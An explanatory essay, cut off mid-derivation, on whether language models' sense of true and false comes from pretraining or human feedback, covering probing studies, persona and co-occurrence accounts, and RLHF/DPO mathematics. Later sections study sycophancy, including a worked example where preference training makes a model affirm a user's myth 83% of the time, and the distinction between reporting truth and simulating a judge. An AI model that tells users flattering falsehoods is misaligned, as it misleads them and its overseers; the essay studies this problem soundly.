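# Whether Language Models Get Their Sense of True and False from Pretraining or from Human Feedback

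## What the question asks and what has to be told apart

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that were trained further, so that they answer a question instead of only continuing the text. Both kinds of model sometimes behave as if they could tell true statements from false ones. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave two open models pairs of statements that differ in one fact, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and the same sentence with a wrong country, and compared the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False". The models ranked nearly all the pairs correctly at every training stage he tested, including the one before any assistant training.

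A language model's sense of true and false could come from pretraining, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, or from the much smaller set of example answers and preference judgements that developers train it on afterwards. Asking which one is responsible combines several questions that can have different answers for the same model.

### How developers make an assistant

Training adjusts a network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, to bring its output closer to a target. In pretraining, which produces a base model, the target is the text itself. For each token (a word or part of a word), the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. True and false sentences are scored in the same way, by how well the network predicted their tokens, and nobody labels them as true or false.

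Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same training objective as pretraining but different text. Developers assemble prompts with example answers, and the model learns to produce the answers. Preference training starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to people's judgements and then adjust the assistant toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Post-training is the usual name for all training after the base model.

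Few developers publish what goes into each stage. The Allen Institute for AI does, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the data for a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. This is the recipe for the version that reasons step by step before it answers, leaving out a short stage on long documents:

| Stage | Data | Who or what wrote it | What training pushes toward |
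|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens: 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code, the rest mathematics and encyclopedia text | Mostly people | Predicting the next token |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens: about a third web pages and PDFs, the rest mostly code, mathematics, questions with answers, instructions and worked reasoning | People and other models | Predicting the next token |
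| SFT | About 2.27 million prompts with answers | Prompts from many collections; answers largely from other models | Imitating the answer |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs of answers | A strong model wrote the better answer, a weak model the worse one | Preferring the strong model's answer |
| Reinforcement learning | Roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and chat | The model in training writes the answers | A higher score from automatic checks or a judging model |

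No person ranked the 200,000 pairs mentioned in this table. The team assumed that a 32-billion-parameter model answers better than one with 0.6 billion, and used that assumption in place of human judgement. People contributed to this "human feedback" by designing the recipe, writing many of the prompts and, less directly, writing the text from which the answering models learned.

The other complication is midtraining, the last part of pretraining. A base model is supposed to have had no assistant training, but the midtraining data for Olmo 3 include instructions with answers, including material from Tülu 3, an earlier post-training collection. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations in the Tülu 3 fine-tuning set and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false. So the Olmo 3 base model had probably been trained on some requests of this kind. Researchers should therefore check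 the midtraining data before crediting a base model's ability to pretraining.

### What it means to represent truth as a direction

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens. In each of several dozen layers, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the sequence. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and the model predicts the next token from the activations at the last position after the final layer. The main experiments in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) use Llama 3.3 70B, in which each list has 8,192 entries.

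Such a list, *h*, is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Suppose a researcher feeds the model several hundred true statements and several hundred false ones, records *h* for each at one layer, averages the two groups, and subtracts:

*w* = mean(*h* for true statements) − mean(*h* for false statements)

The result *w* is a direction in that space. The product *w*·*h* scores any new statement by how far along the direction its activations lie. Here, a model "represents truth as a direction" if true statements that played no part in finding *w* score high and false ones score low. A probe is a more careful way to find such a direction. The common kind, logistic regression, picks *w* and an offset *b* so that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) is as close as possible to the researcher's labels, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe to these labels does not change the model.

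Probes work very well when the statements are all of one kind. Ying and colleagues built separate sets of statements that are true by definition, by experience, by logic, within a work of fiction, or in the sense that they describe conduct people generally accept as ethical. Their probes reached an AUROC above 0.95 within each set, meaning that they scored a random true statement higher than a random false one more than 95% of the time. Probes trained on one set also worked on the others.

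A probe's high score doesn't establish what its direction tracks. Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements about cities and countries and applied it to negated ones, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In the base models of OLMo 2 (the predecessor of Olmo 3) and Apertus (a Swiss open model), the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones. Its direction tracked whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth only when the statement isn't negated. A second probe, trained on the negated statements, separated true from false perfectly, so the base models did represent the truth of these statements, but along a different direction.

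### Truth-like features and what a model takes to be true

Collin Burns stated a general version of this worry in a December 2022 post. He and three colleagues had just published contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a truth direction without labels. He guessed that the only "truth-like" features in language models of the time corresponded very roughly to "what a human would say is true". He thought a future model with more knowledge than any person might also represent a second feature, for what the model itself takes to be true.

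A truth-like judgement is a signal inside a model, or an answer from it, that tracks either whether a statement is true or whether people would call it true. The two agree for most sentences that anyone has tested. Burns suggested using questions that a very capable model can answer and people cannot, because the two should differ there. On these questions, a feature that represents human opinion should give true and false roughly equal odds, while a feature that represents the model's own view should strongly favour one of them. The test works only if the model has knowledge that people lack and connects it to sentences, and Burns said either condition might fail.

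Burns's phrase "what a human would say" is ambiguous because people disagree. Most people and well-informed people would give opposite answers about a popular myth, and pretraining text contains both. A model could have one feature for what is commonly said and another for what a careful source would say, and either would fit the phrase.

We can describe what a model "takes to be true" without implying that it has an inner life. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) defines a model's belief as a quantity inferred from many of its responses to the same case. When the most capable models were asked directly for a probability, that single answer had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from everything else. For weak models the share was much lower, and the inferred belief also fitted their other actions less well. By this definition, some models barely have a belief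 to report. For models that do have one, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes to be true, so an honest model with a mistaken belief gives a false answer.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-wrote a 2021 report on how to draw out what a model knows, replied under Burns's post. Burns had presented the absence of human labels as the main advance, but Christiano thought that labels were a side issue and that the core question was how simply a model represents truth. His reasoning depends on a distinction from the 2021 report, which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. When developers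 train a model on questions that people can check, both strategies give the same answers, so the labels don't favor either one, and training will tend to settle on whichever is simpler to compute. If truth lies along one direction, reading it off is far simpler than simulating a judge, and methods with or without labels should find it. If truth is spread through the network in some complicated way, both kinds of method will struggle.

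Christiano gave better than even odds that reporting the truth would be simpler in this sense, at least for some time past human level. Burns put a closely related hypothesis at 75 to 80%, largely because the prompt or the training could be adjusted to make it true. Christiano's doubt was about models that understand things people do not, because he had no clear picture of why such a model would represent claims in human language simply at all. He also pointed out that a model will have a clean internal feature for the answer it is about to give. A probe that finds this feature only shows what the model will say, which can be learned by reading its output.

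Christiano's point changes what each stage of training might have to supply. If pretraining leaves the model with a simple truth direction, training on a few labels can tie its answers to that direction, and the labels will seem to have taught the model more than they did. If there is no such direction, training on the labels has to produce a new representation, which may track what the labeller would say rather than what is true.

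### Representation, report and pressure

It helps to ask separately about the origins of a model's representation of truth, its habit of reporting the truth, and the pressure to depart from it. A single misconception is enough to show how these three differ.

The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon, though many people believe it is. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a paper on cleaning up truthfulness tests, uses the question of whether it is visible as an example. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that *CHORD* (2026) describes as drawing out common misconceptions and false imitative responses, is full of similar questions. If someone types the question into a base model, the model continues the text, and the most likely continuation depends on what sort of document the text seems to be. After a page of pub trivia, it may well be "Yes". EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes the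 general point that people often say false things, so the most likely continuation is not always the most truthful one. This "Yes" is poor evidence about the model's activations, which may still separate the myth from its correction well, because the web contains plenty of both.

Suppose the developers fine-tune the model on example answers from a knowledgeable helper, and it then answers "No" when asked whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. If a probe separated myth from fact equally well before and after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning taught the model to report what it knew but supplied little of the knowledge. Now suppose the user insists that the Wall is visible and says a documentary showed it, and the model agrees, although nothing in the exchange is evidence that the Wall is visible. Something in training made the model more likely to agree than to repeat its answer, and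 this need not be what gave it the knowledge or the habit of reporting it.

The story is made up, but measurements on real models show that representing truth and reporting it can arise at different stages of training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found very similar truthfulness directions in base, fine-tuned and final models, which suggests that the representation comes from pretraining. For reporting, the clearest case is again Laubrock's negated statements. He scored answers by *d′*, which is zero when they are no better than chance and negative when they rank false statements above true ones. The Apertus base model scored −0.88, although a probe on its activations made no errors. After SFT it scored 4.54, the highest value the test allowed. But the base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly. The source of the reporting habit therefore depends on the model,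 and quite possibly on what its developers put into midtraining.

The evidence is divided on which training stage makes models more likely to agree with a mistaken user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of such agreement in Olmo 3 7B Instruct more than doubled during direct preference optimization (DPO). *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that most of the rise in two other model families happened before preference training began.

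The boundaries between the parts are not sharp, because post-training can change a representation that came mostly from pretraining. In OLMo 2, Laubrock traced much of the repair to a change in how the middle layers encode the negated statement itself, so SFT altered that model's representation as well as its use. Ying and colleagues found that post-training moves the direction for answers changed to please a user further from the directions for other kinds of truth.

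### Two kinds of human data

The question contrasts two kinds of training data that differ mainly in why they were produced. People wrote nearly all the pretraining text, for their own purposes rather than to teach a machine. It includes encyclopedia entries, lab reports, rumours and lies, with no labels to distinguish them. A model that got its sense of true and false from this text would still have learned it from human writing, not worked it out by itself. Feedback data consist of answers to particular questions, with judgements of how good the answers are. People, or models standing in for them, make these judgements in order to train the model.

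Whether a model's sense of true and false comes from pretraining or from human feedback matters most for claims that human evaluators cannot judge. Developers can train a model to say what evaluators believe to be true, which works as long as the evaluators can assess the claims. When they can't, they will sometimes reward a convincing falsehood, and a model whose sense of truth came from their labels would have no other basis for telling true from false. If pretraining supplies the representation of truth, developers may be able to elicit it with few labels or none. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues report a label-free method that is competitive with training on human labels for identifying common misconceptions, checking solutions to mathematics problems, and judging which answers are helpful.

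People can do all of those tasks. A model that got its sense of true and false from pretraining would not depend on its labellers' errors, but if it learned from text only what a person would say, its judgement would still be limited to what people know. Christiano's reservation about this whole line of work is that language models learn from human-level text, so success with them may not carry over to a model that has surpassed human level.

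## How predicting text could produce a sense of truth

Base models contain truth directions, even though pretraining treats true and false sentences alike. This needs explaining because the simplest expectation is that a base model will repeat whatever people write most often, without computing whether it is true. An explanation has to show how computing the truth of one statement could help a model predict the text around it. Researchers have proposed two related accounts. One is that the model infers what kind of writer produced the text. Another is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that detects one falsehood can predict that more are likely.

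### Working out who is writing

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, use the word "agent" for any source of text, such as a newspaper, a health authority or a conspiracy site, each with its own beliefs and style. Agents that are usually right tend to resemble one another, perhaps in their formal tone or in the facts they agree on. The team calls these shared features a truthful persona, where "truthful" means consistent with facts that most experts in the field accept. A model that recognizes the persona in a few sentences about vaccines can better predict what the same writer will say about the climate. This works only if truthful writers have recognizable features in common.

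The team looked for a persona in a real model by putting TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, which had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. A grading model marked each answer as truthful or not. The team then trained probes to predict that mark from Alpaca's activations on the question, before it began to answer. The best layer reached an F1 score of about 65% (F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number, and 100% is perfect). Probes scored higher the closer they were to the end of the question. A probe on the instruction, which was the same every time, did no better than guessing. So something in a question's wording makes a true or a false answer more likely, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that it is the question's style or a false assumption built into it.

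They also fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164. The questions have almost no facts in common, so learning that blood type doesn't determine personality is no help with a question about weather and climate. For comparison, they fine-tuned on the same number of examples from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Truthful on TruthfulQA, grading model | Truthful on TruthfulQA, human graders | Truthful on a separate set of misconceptions, human graders |
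|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Fine-tuning Alpaca on a fifth of TruthfulQA, about 160 examples, worked as well as fine-tuning it on four fifths. About 160 examples are too few to teach a model much about the world, which suggests that the training switched Alpaca to a way of answering it already had.

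Part of the gain may come from the model simply learning to say "no" more, which is often the right answer because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On the separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score by only five points, well within the margin of error, although untruthful fine-tuning still lowered it by more than twenty. Because Alpaca had already been through instruction tuning, neither experiment can show that the persona came from pretraining.

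Joshi and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch on text they could control. Each line named an agent, then gave an operation on two numbers and a result. Each operation had two readings, and the team randomly picked one to count as true. For example, if the true reading of an operation is addition and the false one is subtraction, its result for 3 and 2 is 5 under the true reading and 1 under the false one. In one version of the data, two agents used the true reading at least 80% of the time on every operation, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about different operations, so no group of agents was truthful in general.

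The team trained probes on half of the operations to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful, and tested them on the rest. The probes did better when the data contained a truthful group. The group also changed what the models predicted for operations an agent had never used. If an agent had been truthful on three operations and had never used the fourth, a model trained with a truthful group predicted that the agent would use the true reading of the fourth. A model trained without one predicted the false reading, because the most similar agent in its training data used that reading.

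Just before the model produced an answer, probes could recover the truthful answer with 92 to 100% accuracy and the untruthful one with 79 to 96%, whichever agent the line named. Control probes for the answers to unrelated operations were at most 48% accurate. The small model had apparently computed both answers, and the agent's name determined which one it gave. If large models work in the same way, fine-tuning for truthfulness only has to change which answer they give.

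The arithmetic setting makes conditions easier for the hypothesis. A single token identifies the agent, whereas a model trained on web text has to infer the writer from the prose. True and false answers are also equally hard to compute. In the probing experiment, the two groups of agents are the same size, and calling one group's interpretation "true" makes no difference to the data. The model learned that there were two groups, but not which one the researchers called truthful.

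### How a model could learn which sources to trust

To favour the more accurate group of sources, a model needs some link between a recognizable kind of source and accuracy. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for such a link by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting biographies in different styles. For example, a newspaper-style text might give Nanjing as the birthplace and a novel-style text Paris. After training, the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel version in 63.9% of test statements, and than a social-media version in 60.7%. It favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 59.5%. The preference for newspapers was just as strong when the test statements were written in the style of a novel.

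The team then showed how such a preference can arise. They attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and added further texts that mostly agreed with one group. The model came to favour that group even when it had no other evidence about a person. The same method also changed the preference for newspaper style over novel style that Llama 2 had acquired in pretraining. The preference disappeared when the additional texts agreed equally often with both styles, and it reversed when they agreed with the novel-style texts nine times as often. The model favours sources that agree with the rest of its training text, and style matters because it helps to identify the source.

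Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a similar effect when the only mark of a source was a random string of characters. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a base model, by ordinary next-token prediction on two kinds of short document. Some defined an alias for a famous person, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and others asked and answered questions about the alias. Each definition carried one of two random strings as a tag, one for definitions that always agreed with the answers and the other for definitions that never did. The team then trained the model on new definitions alone. It answered questions about the new aliases slightly better when their definitions carried the reliable tag. However, when the team asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions whose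 tag it had never seen before than with those that carried the reliable tag, and the team could not explain why.

Both experiments used fine-tuning, so they show what next-token prediction can do, but not what it did during pretraining on web text. They still remove one objection to the persona account, that a model could never learn which sources are reliable without truth labels.

A more recent experiment complicates this account. If a truth direction only reflected the kind of writer the model was imitating, it should shift when the model plays a character with different beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98%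 of the time. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, probe scores for falsehoods the character would have believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether carries light, rose by only 0.05.

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general, moved the scores further. It raised the scores of false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators by 0.28. Role-play barely changed the scores. This fits the arithmetic result, in which the model held both answers and the agent determined which one it gave. It doesn't fit the simplest persona account, which equates the truth signal with the current persona. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model takes it to be true.

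### What one hidden bit is worth

The second account relies on which statements appear together, rather than on styles or recognizable writers. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that in ordinary text, true statements are more likely to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat.

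They reduce this to sequences of four tokens, *x y x′ y′*. The subjects are *x* and *x′*, for example "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and *y* and *y′* are the attributes stated for them. Each subject has one correct attribute, *g*(*x*). Before each sequence, the generator flips a weighted coin, *T*. With probability ρ, *T* is true and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the generator draws both at random from the full set of attributes, *A*.

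Suppose that a model has memorized every correct attribute but makes no use of *T*. Its best prediction for the second attribute is then the same in every sequence:

P(*y′* = *g*(*x′*)) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/|*A*|

P(*y′* = any particular wrong attribute) = (1 − ρ)/|*A*|

A model can do better if its predictions depend on *T*. It should give the correct attribute probability 1 in a true sequence and every attribute probability 1/|*A*| in a false one. The model can infer *T* from the first pair. If *y* matches the attribute it has memorized for *x*, the sequence is almost certainly true, because a random attribute would match with probability only 1/|*A*|.

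The average saving is the difference between the two models' penalties. As the number of attributes grows, it approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

*H*₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, using *T* reduces the loss by exactly 1 bit. In a true sequence, a model that ignores *T* gives the correct attribute a probability of one half, so its loss is 1 bit, compared with 0 for a model that uses *T*. In a false sequence, the model that ignores *T* gives each attribute half the probability it should, which adds 1 bit to its loss.

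With ρ = 0.99, ignoring *T* in a true sequence adds only 0.0145 bits to the penalty that pretraining minimizes. In a false sequence it adds 6.64 bits, because the model has put nearly all its probability on an answer that almost never appears there. The average is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. Tracking truth therefore lowers the penalty even when only one sequence in a hundred is false, though by about a twelfth as much as at even odds.

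### How a single layer can check a statement

This saving explains why training might favour a truth signal. To see how a network could compute one, Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a transformer with a single layer, in which each subject and attribute has its own entries in the list of activations. Attention is fixed, so each position receives the average of what it and the earlier positions contribute. Training changes only one matrix, which determines what each token contributes. After training, the matrix does roughly the following, with all the sizes set to 1 for simplicity:

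1. The subject "capital of France" adds 1 to the entry for the attribute that the model has memorized for it, Paris, and subtracts 1 from its own entry.
2. The stated attribute does the reverse. "Paris" adds 1 to the entry for the subject it belongs to, the capital of France, and subtracts 1 from its own entry.
3. The contributions meet at the next positions. If the text said "Paris", everything cancels. If it said "Rome", four entries are left over: +1 for Paris, −1 for Rome, +1 for the capital of Italy and −1 for the capital of France.

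The model therefore compares the memorized attribute with the stated one by subtracting one from the other, and the resulting activation vector is longer when they don't match. If the subject's contributions have sizes α₁ and β₁ and the attribute's have sizes α₂ and β₂, a mismatch adds 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ to the vector's squared length.

A probe cannot detect this difference yet, because it takes a weighted sum of the entries, and the leftover entries differ from one falsehood to the next. For example, pairing France with Paris and Italy with Rome contributes the same total as pairing France with Rome and Italy with Paris. Any weighted sum therefore gives the two true pairs the same total as the two false pairs, so it can't score both true pairs above both false ones.

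Normalization, a standard step in transformers, fixes this by dividing the list by its length. Every list contains an entry of 1 that marks the position. At the position of *y*, averaging halves the contributions, so the squared length is 2 after a true pair and 3 after a false one. Dividing by the length turns this 1 into 1/√2 (about 0.71) for every true pair and 1/√3 (about 0.58) for every false pair. A probe can use that entry alone to distinguish true statements from false ones, whatever the statement is about.

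The same step improves the next prediction. After a true pair, the shorter length enlarges the entry for the second subject's memorized attribute, so the model predicts that attribute confidently. After a false pair, the leftover +1 for Paris ties with the entry for that attribute, so the model spreads its probability more widely.

### From the toy model to real language models

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of the one-layer model, including attention, learning went through two phases. With 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, the model memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, and it then predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even after a false statement. A probe could not separate true sequences from false ones until around 7,500 batches, or about a million examples, when the separation appeared abruptly. The model's confidence in the correct attribute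 after false statements fell at roughly the same time. As in the analysis, the separation appeared only after normalization.

The signal appeared sooner when more of the text was false. It still formed at ρ = 0.999, but later, and it never formed when there were no false sequences. The analysis with fixed attention had predicted that it would form even without false sequences, but when attention could learn, the model stopped attending to the first pair, which carried no useful information.

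The team repeated the test in English with CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same type, then joined statements in pairs that were both true or both false. On these pairs they trained small but otherwise ordinary transformers with two, five and nine layers. The models again memorized first and developed the truth signal later, and by the end the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. Each model learned only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show that one direction works across unrelated subjects, the most striking property of truth directions in large models.

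Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, behaves as the hypothesis predicts. The team had it complete statements about which language a person speaks, after either two true or two false statements of the same kind. The correct answer was 4.55 times less likely after false statements than after true ones. The team then steered the model by computing a truth direction as a difference of averages and adding three times that direction to the activations at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements. So the model's predictions depend on whether the preceding text is true, and the truth direction contributes to this. Neither test shows that the dependence came from false statements clustering in the pretraining data.

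The team came closest to observing pretraining directly in its analysis of Pythia 6.9B, for which EleutherAI released checkpoints from throughout training. Pythia is a base model, so post-training cannot explain its representations. At each checkpoint, the team measured how often the model completed a fact correctly, how much less certain its predictions were after false statements than after true ones, and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true or false.

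| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false statements (entropy) | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.479 | 0.818 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

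The probe found no truth signal in the untrained network, so the later scores are probably not an accident of the architecture. Pretraining alone produced a modest signal for whether the preceding text was true, but the signal doesn't develop as the toy model predicts. It rises together with memorization, with no long delay between them. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because Pythia's training data kept introducing new facts. They also found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. They offer their mechanism as one way a truth signal could arise, and the Pythia results suggest that large models use at least partly different mechanisms.

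### Whether false statements really cluster

The argument depends on false statements appearing together in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues take their evidence for this from MAVEN-FACT, a collection of documents in which annotators labelled each mention of an event by whether it happened. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same document would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high, and they concluded that false assertions tend to cluster in the same article.

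But *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the certain-false label to events that, according to the text, certainly did not happen, not to false assertions. The annotators ignored anything they knew about the world. In one example, a driver brakes and reverses the engine but is "unable to stop in time". The event "stop" gets the certain-false label, although the sentence may be accurate. A truthful article about a cancelled expedition would contain many such events. Invented events wouldn't get the label if the article said that they had happened.

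The annotation rules could also produce some of the clustering. If an event did not happen, one rule gives the same label to the events recorded as its preconditions, which are in the same document. The documents are also an odd place to look for falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who assembled the underlying collection in *MAVEN*, took them from Wikipedia.

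These figures show that negated events cluster, but not whether false claims do. It is still plausible that false claims cluster, since some sites publish far more of them than others. The behaviour of Llama 3 8B also supports this indirectly. The model becomes less sure after false statements, which would not have improved its predictions in training if false statements on the web were unrelated to the text that followed. A proper test would take claims from ordinary web pages, check them against outside sources, and count how often the false ones share a page.

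### When the most common answer is wrong

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the "true" attribute of a subject in their toy model is simply the one that appears with it most often in the training data. The model has no other access to the world. The errors in its data are also harmless because they are spread across many wrong attributes. Even with ρ = 0.5 and 512 attributes, the correct attribute appears with its subject about half the time, while each wrong one appears about one time in a thousand.

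Popular errors are different because many people make the same one. If most text about the Great Wall of China said it was visible from the Moon, a model of this kind would memorize the myth as the correct attribute. A sentence denying the myth would then produce the mismatch, and the truth direction would mark the correction as false.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) measured how much the kind of error matters. He trained transformers from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every incorrect solution his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution 50% of the total probability of these solutions.

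With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%. This was a real preference but a small one, and the smaller models trained on the same data didn't show it. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, and Krestnikov puts the small shortfall from 50% down to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Larger models, up to 3 billion parameters, didn't favour the truth over a consistent false rule either. (One false rule of a different design did lose some probability to the correct answer, for reasons he could not establish.)

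The effect of frequency also depended on the kind of error. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the model still gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. The correct solution had no such advantage when the errors followed a consistent false rule. The model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. So predicting text can filter out mistakes that people make in many different ways, but a shared misconception resembles the consistent false rule, and the model favours whichever answer is more common.

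Unlike Krestnikov's problems, real text contains signs of who wrote it, and the persona account could help here. People who repeat a myth often write differently from people who correct it, and the two groups' other claims differ in how well they agree with the rest of the training text. A model that has learned to give more weight to careful sources could represent the correction as true even where the myth is more common. Li and colleagues' experiments with biographies show that such cues can decide between two versions of a fact that appear equally often, but not how large a majority the cues can overcome.

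The cues also can't help when careful writers share the mistake, or when nobody has written down the right answer. Joshi and colleagues note that, under their hypothesis, a model could not extend its truthfulness to contexts in which it had seen no truthful statements. A sense of truth learned in either of these ways would be close to what Burns called "what a human would say is true", with more weight on people whose other statements are true.

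## What preference labels can teach a model about truth

A preference label doesn't record why a labeller chose one answer over another, or whether either is true, so truth can affect preference training only by influencing that choice. People often reject answers they can see are wrong, so labels might teach a model a good deal about truth. But labels might also teach it to give false answers that people like.

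### How choices become a training signal

In the usual procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a fine-tuned model writes two answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, to a prompt *x*, and a labeller picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for turning paired comparisons into scores, assumes that every answer has a reward *r* and that

P(labeller prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

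Here σ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time.

Nobody can observe *r* directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate it. This is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, with *y*_w the chosen answer and *y*_l the rejected one, the penalty is

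−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l))

The total penalty is lowest when the reward model predicts each answer's share of wins correctly. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximize

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the starting one. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. Developers include it because the reward model is only accurate for answers similar to those it learned from. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the starting one. The exact solution is

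new probability of *y* = starting probability of *y* × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. In this idealized form, preference training changes how often the model gives answers that it could already produce. Rafailov and colleagues describe its purpose in similar terms. A model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but it should not state the misconception as fact half the time.

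### When a false answer earns more reward

Suppose a user says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and asks whether that's right. The starting model gives the true answer with probability 0.6 and a flattering false one with probability 0.4. The reward for the false answer is 1 unit higher, and β is 0.5.

| Answer | Starting probability | Relative reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
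|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| False | 0.4 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.96 | 0.83 |

A lead of 1 means labellers chose the false answer 73% of the time, but the trained model gives it 83% of the time. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the model's starting odds of giving the false answer by the square of the labellers' odds of choosing it, which are about 2.7 to 1. With β = 1, it would multiply them by the labellers' odds without squaring.

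The result also depends on how firmly the starting model favors the true answer, measured by that answer's lead over its rival in log-probability. Here the lead is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and training subtracts 1/0.5 = 2 from it, which makes the rival more likely. If the starting model had given the true answer with probability 0.99, the lead would have been 4.6, and the model would still give the true answer 93% of the time after training on the same labels.

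This calculation doesn't require the model's internal judgement of truth to change. The formula covers only the probabilities of answers, and many different settings of the weights produce the same probabilities. It therefore can't show whether preference training changes only which answer the model gives, as the agent's name did in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, or also changes the model's representation of truth.

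### How direct preference optimization reaches the same target

To derive DPO, Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(new probability / starting probability) + β log *Z*(*x*)

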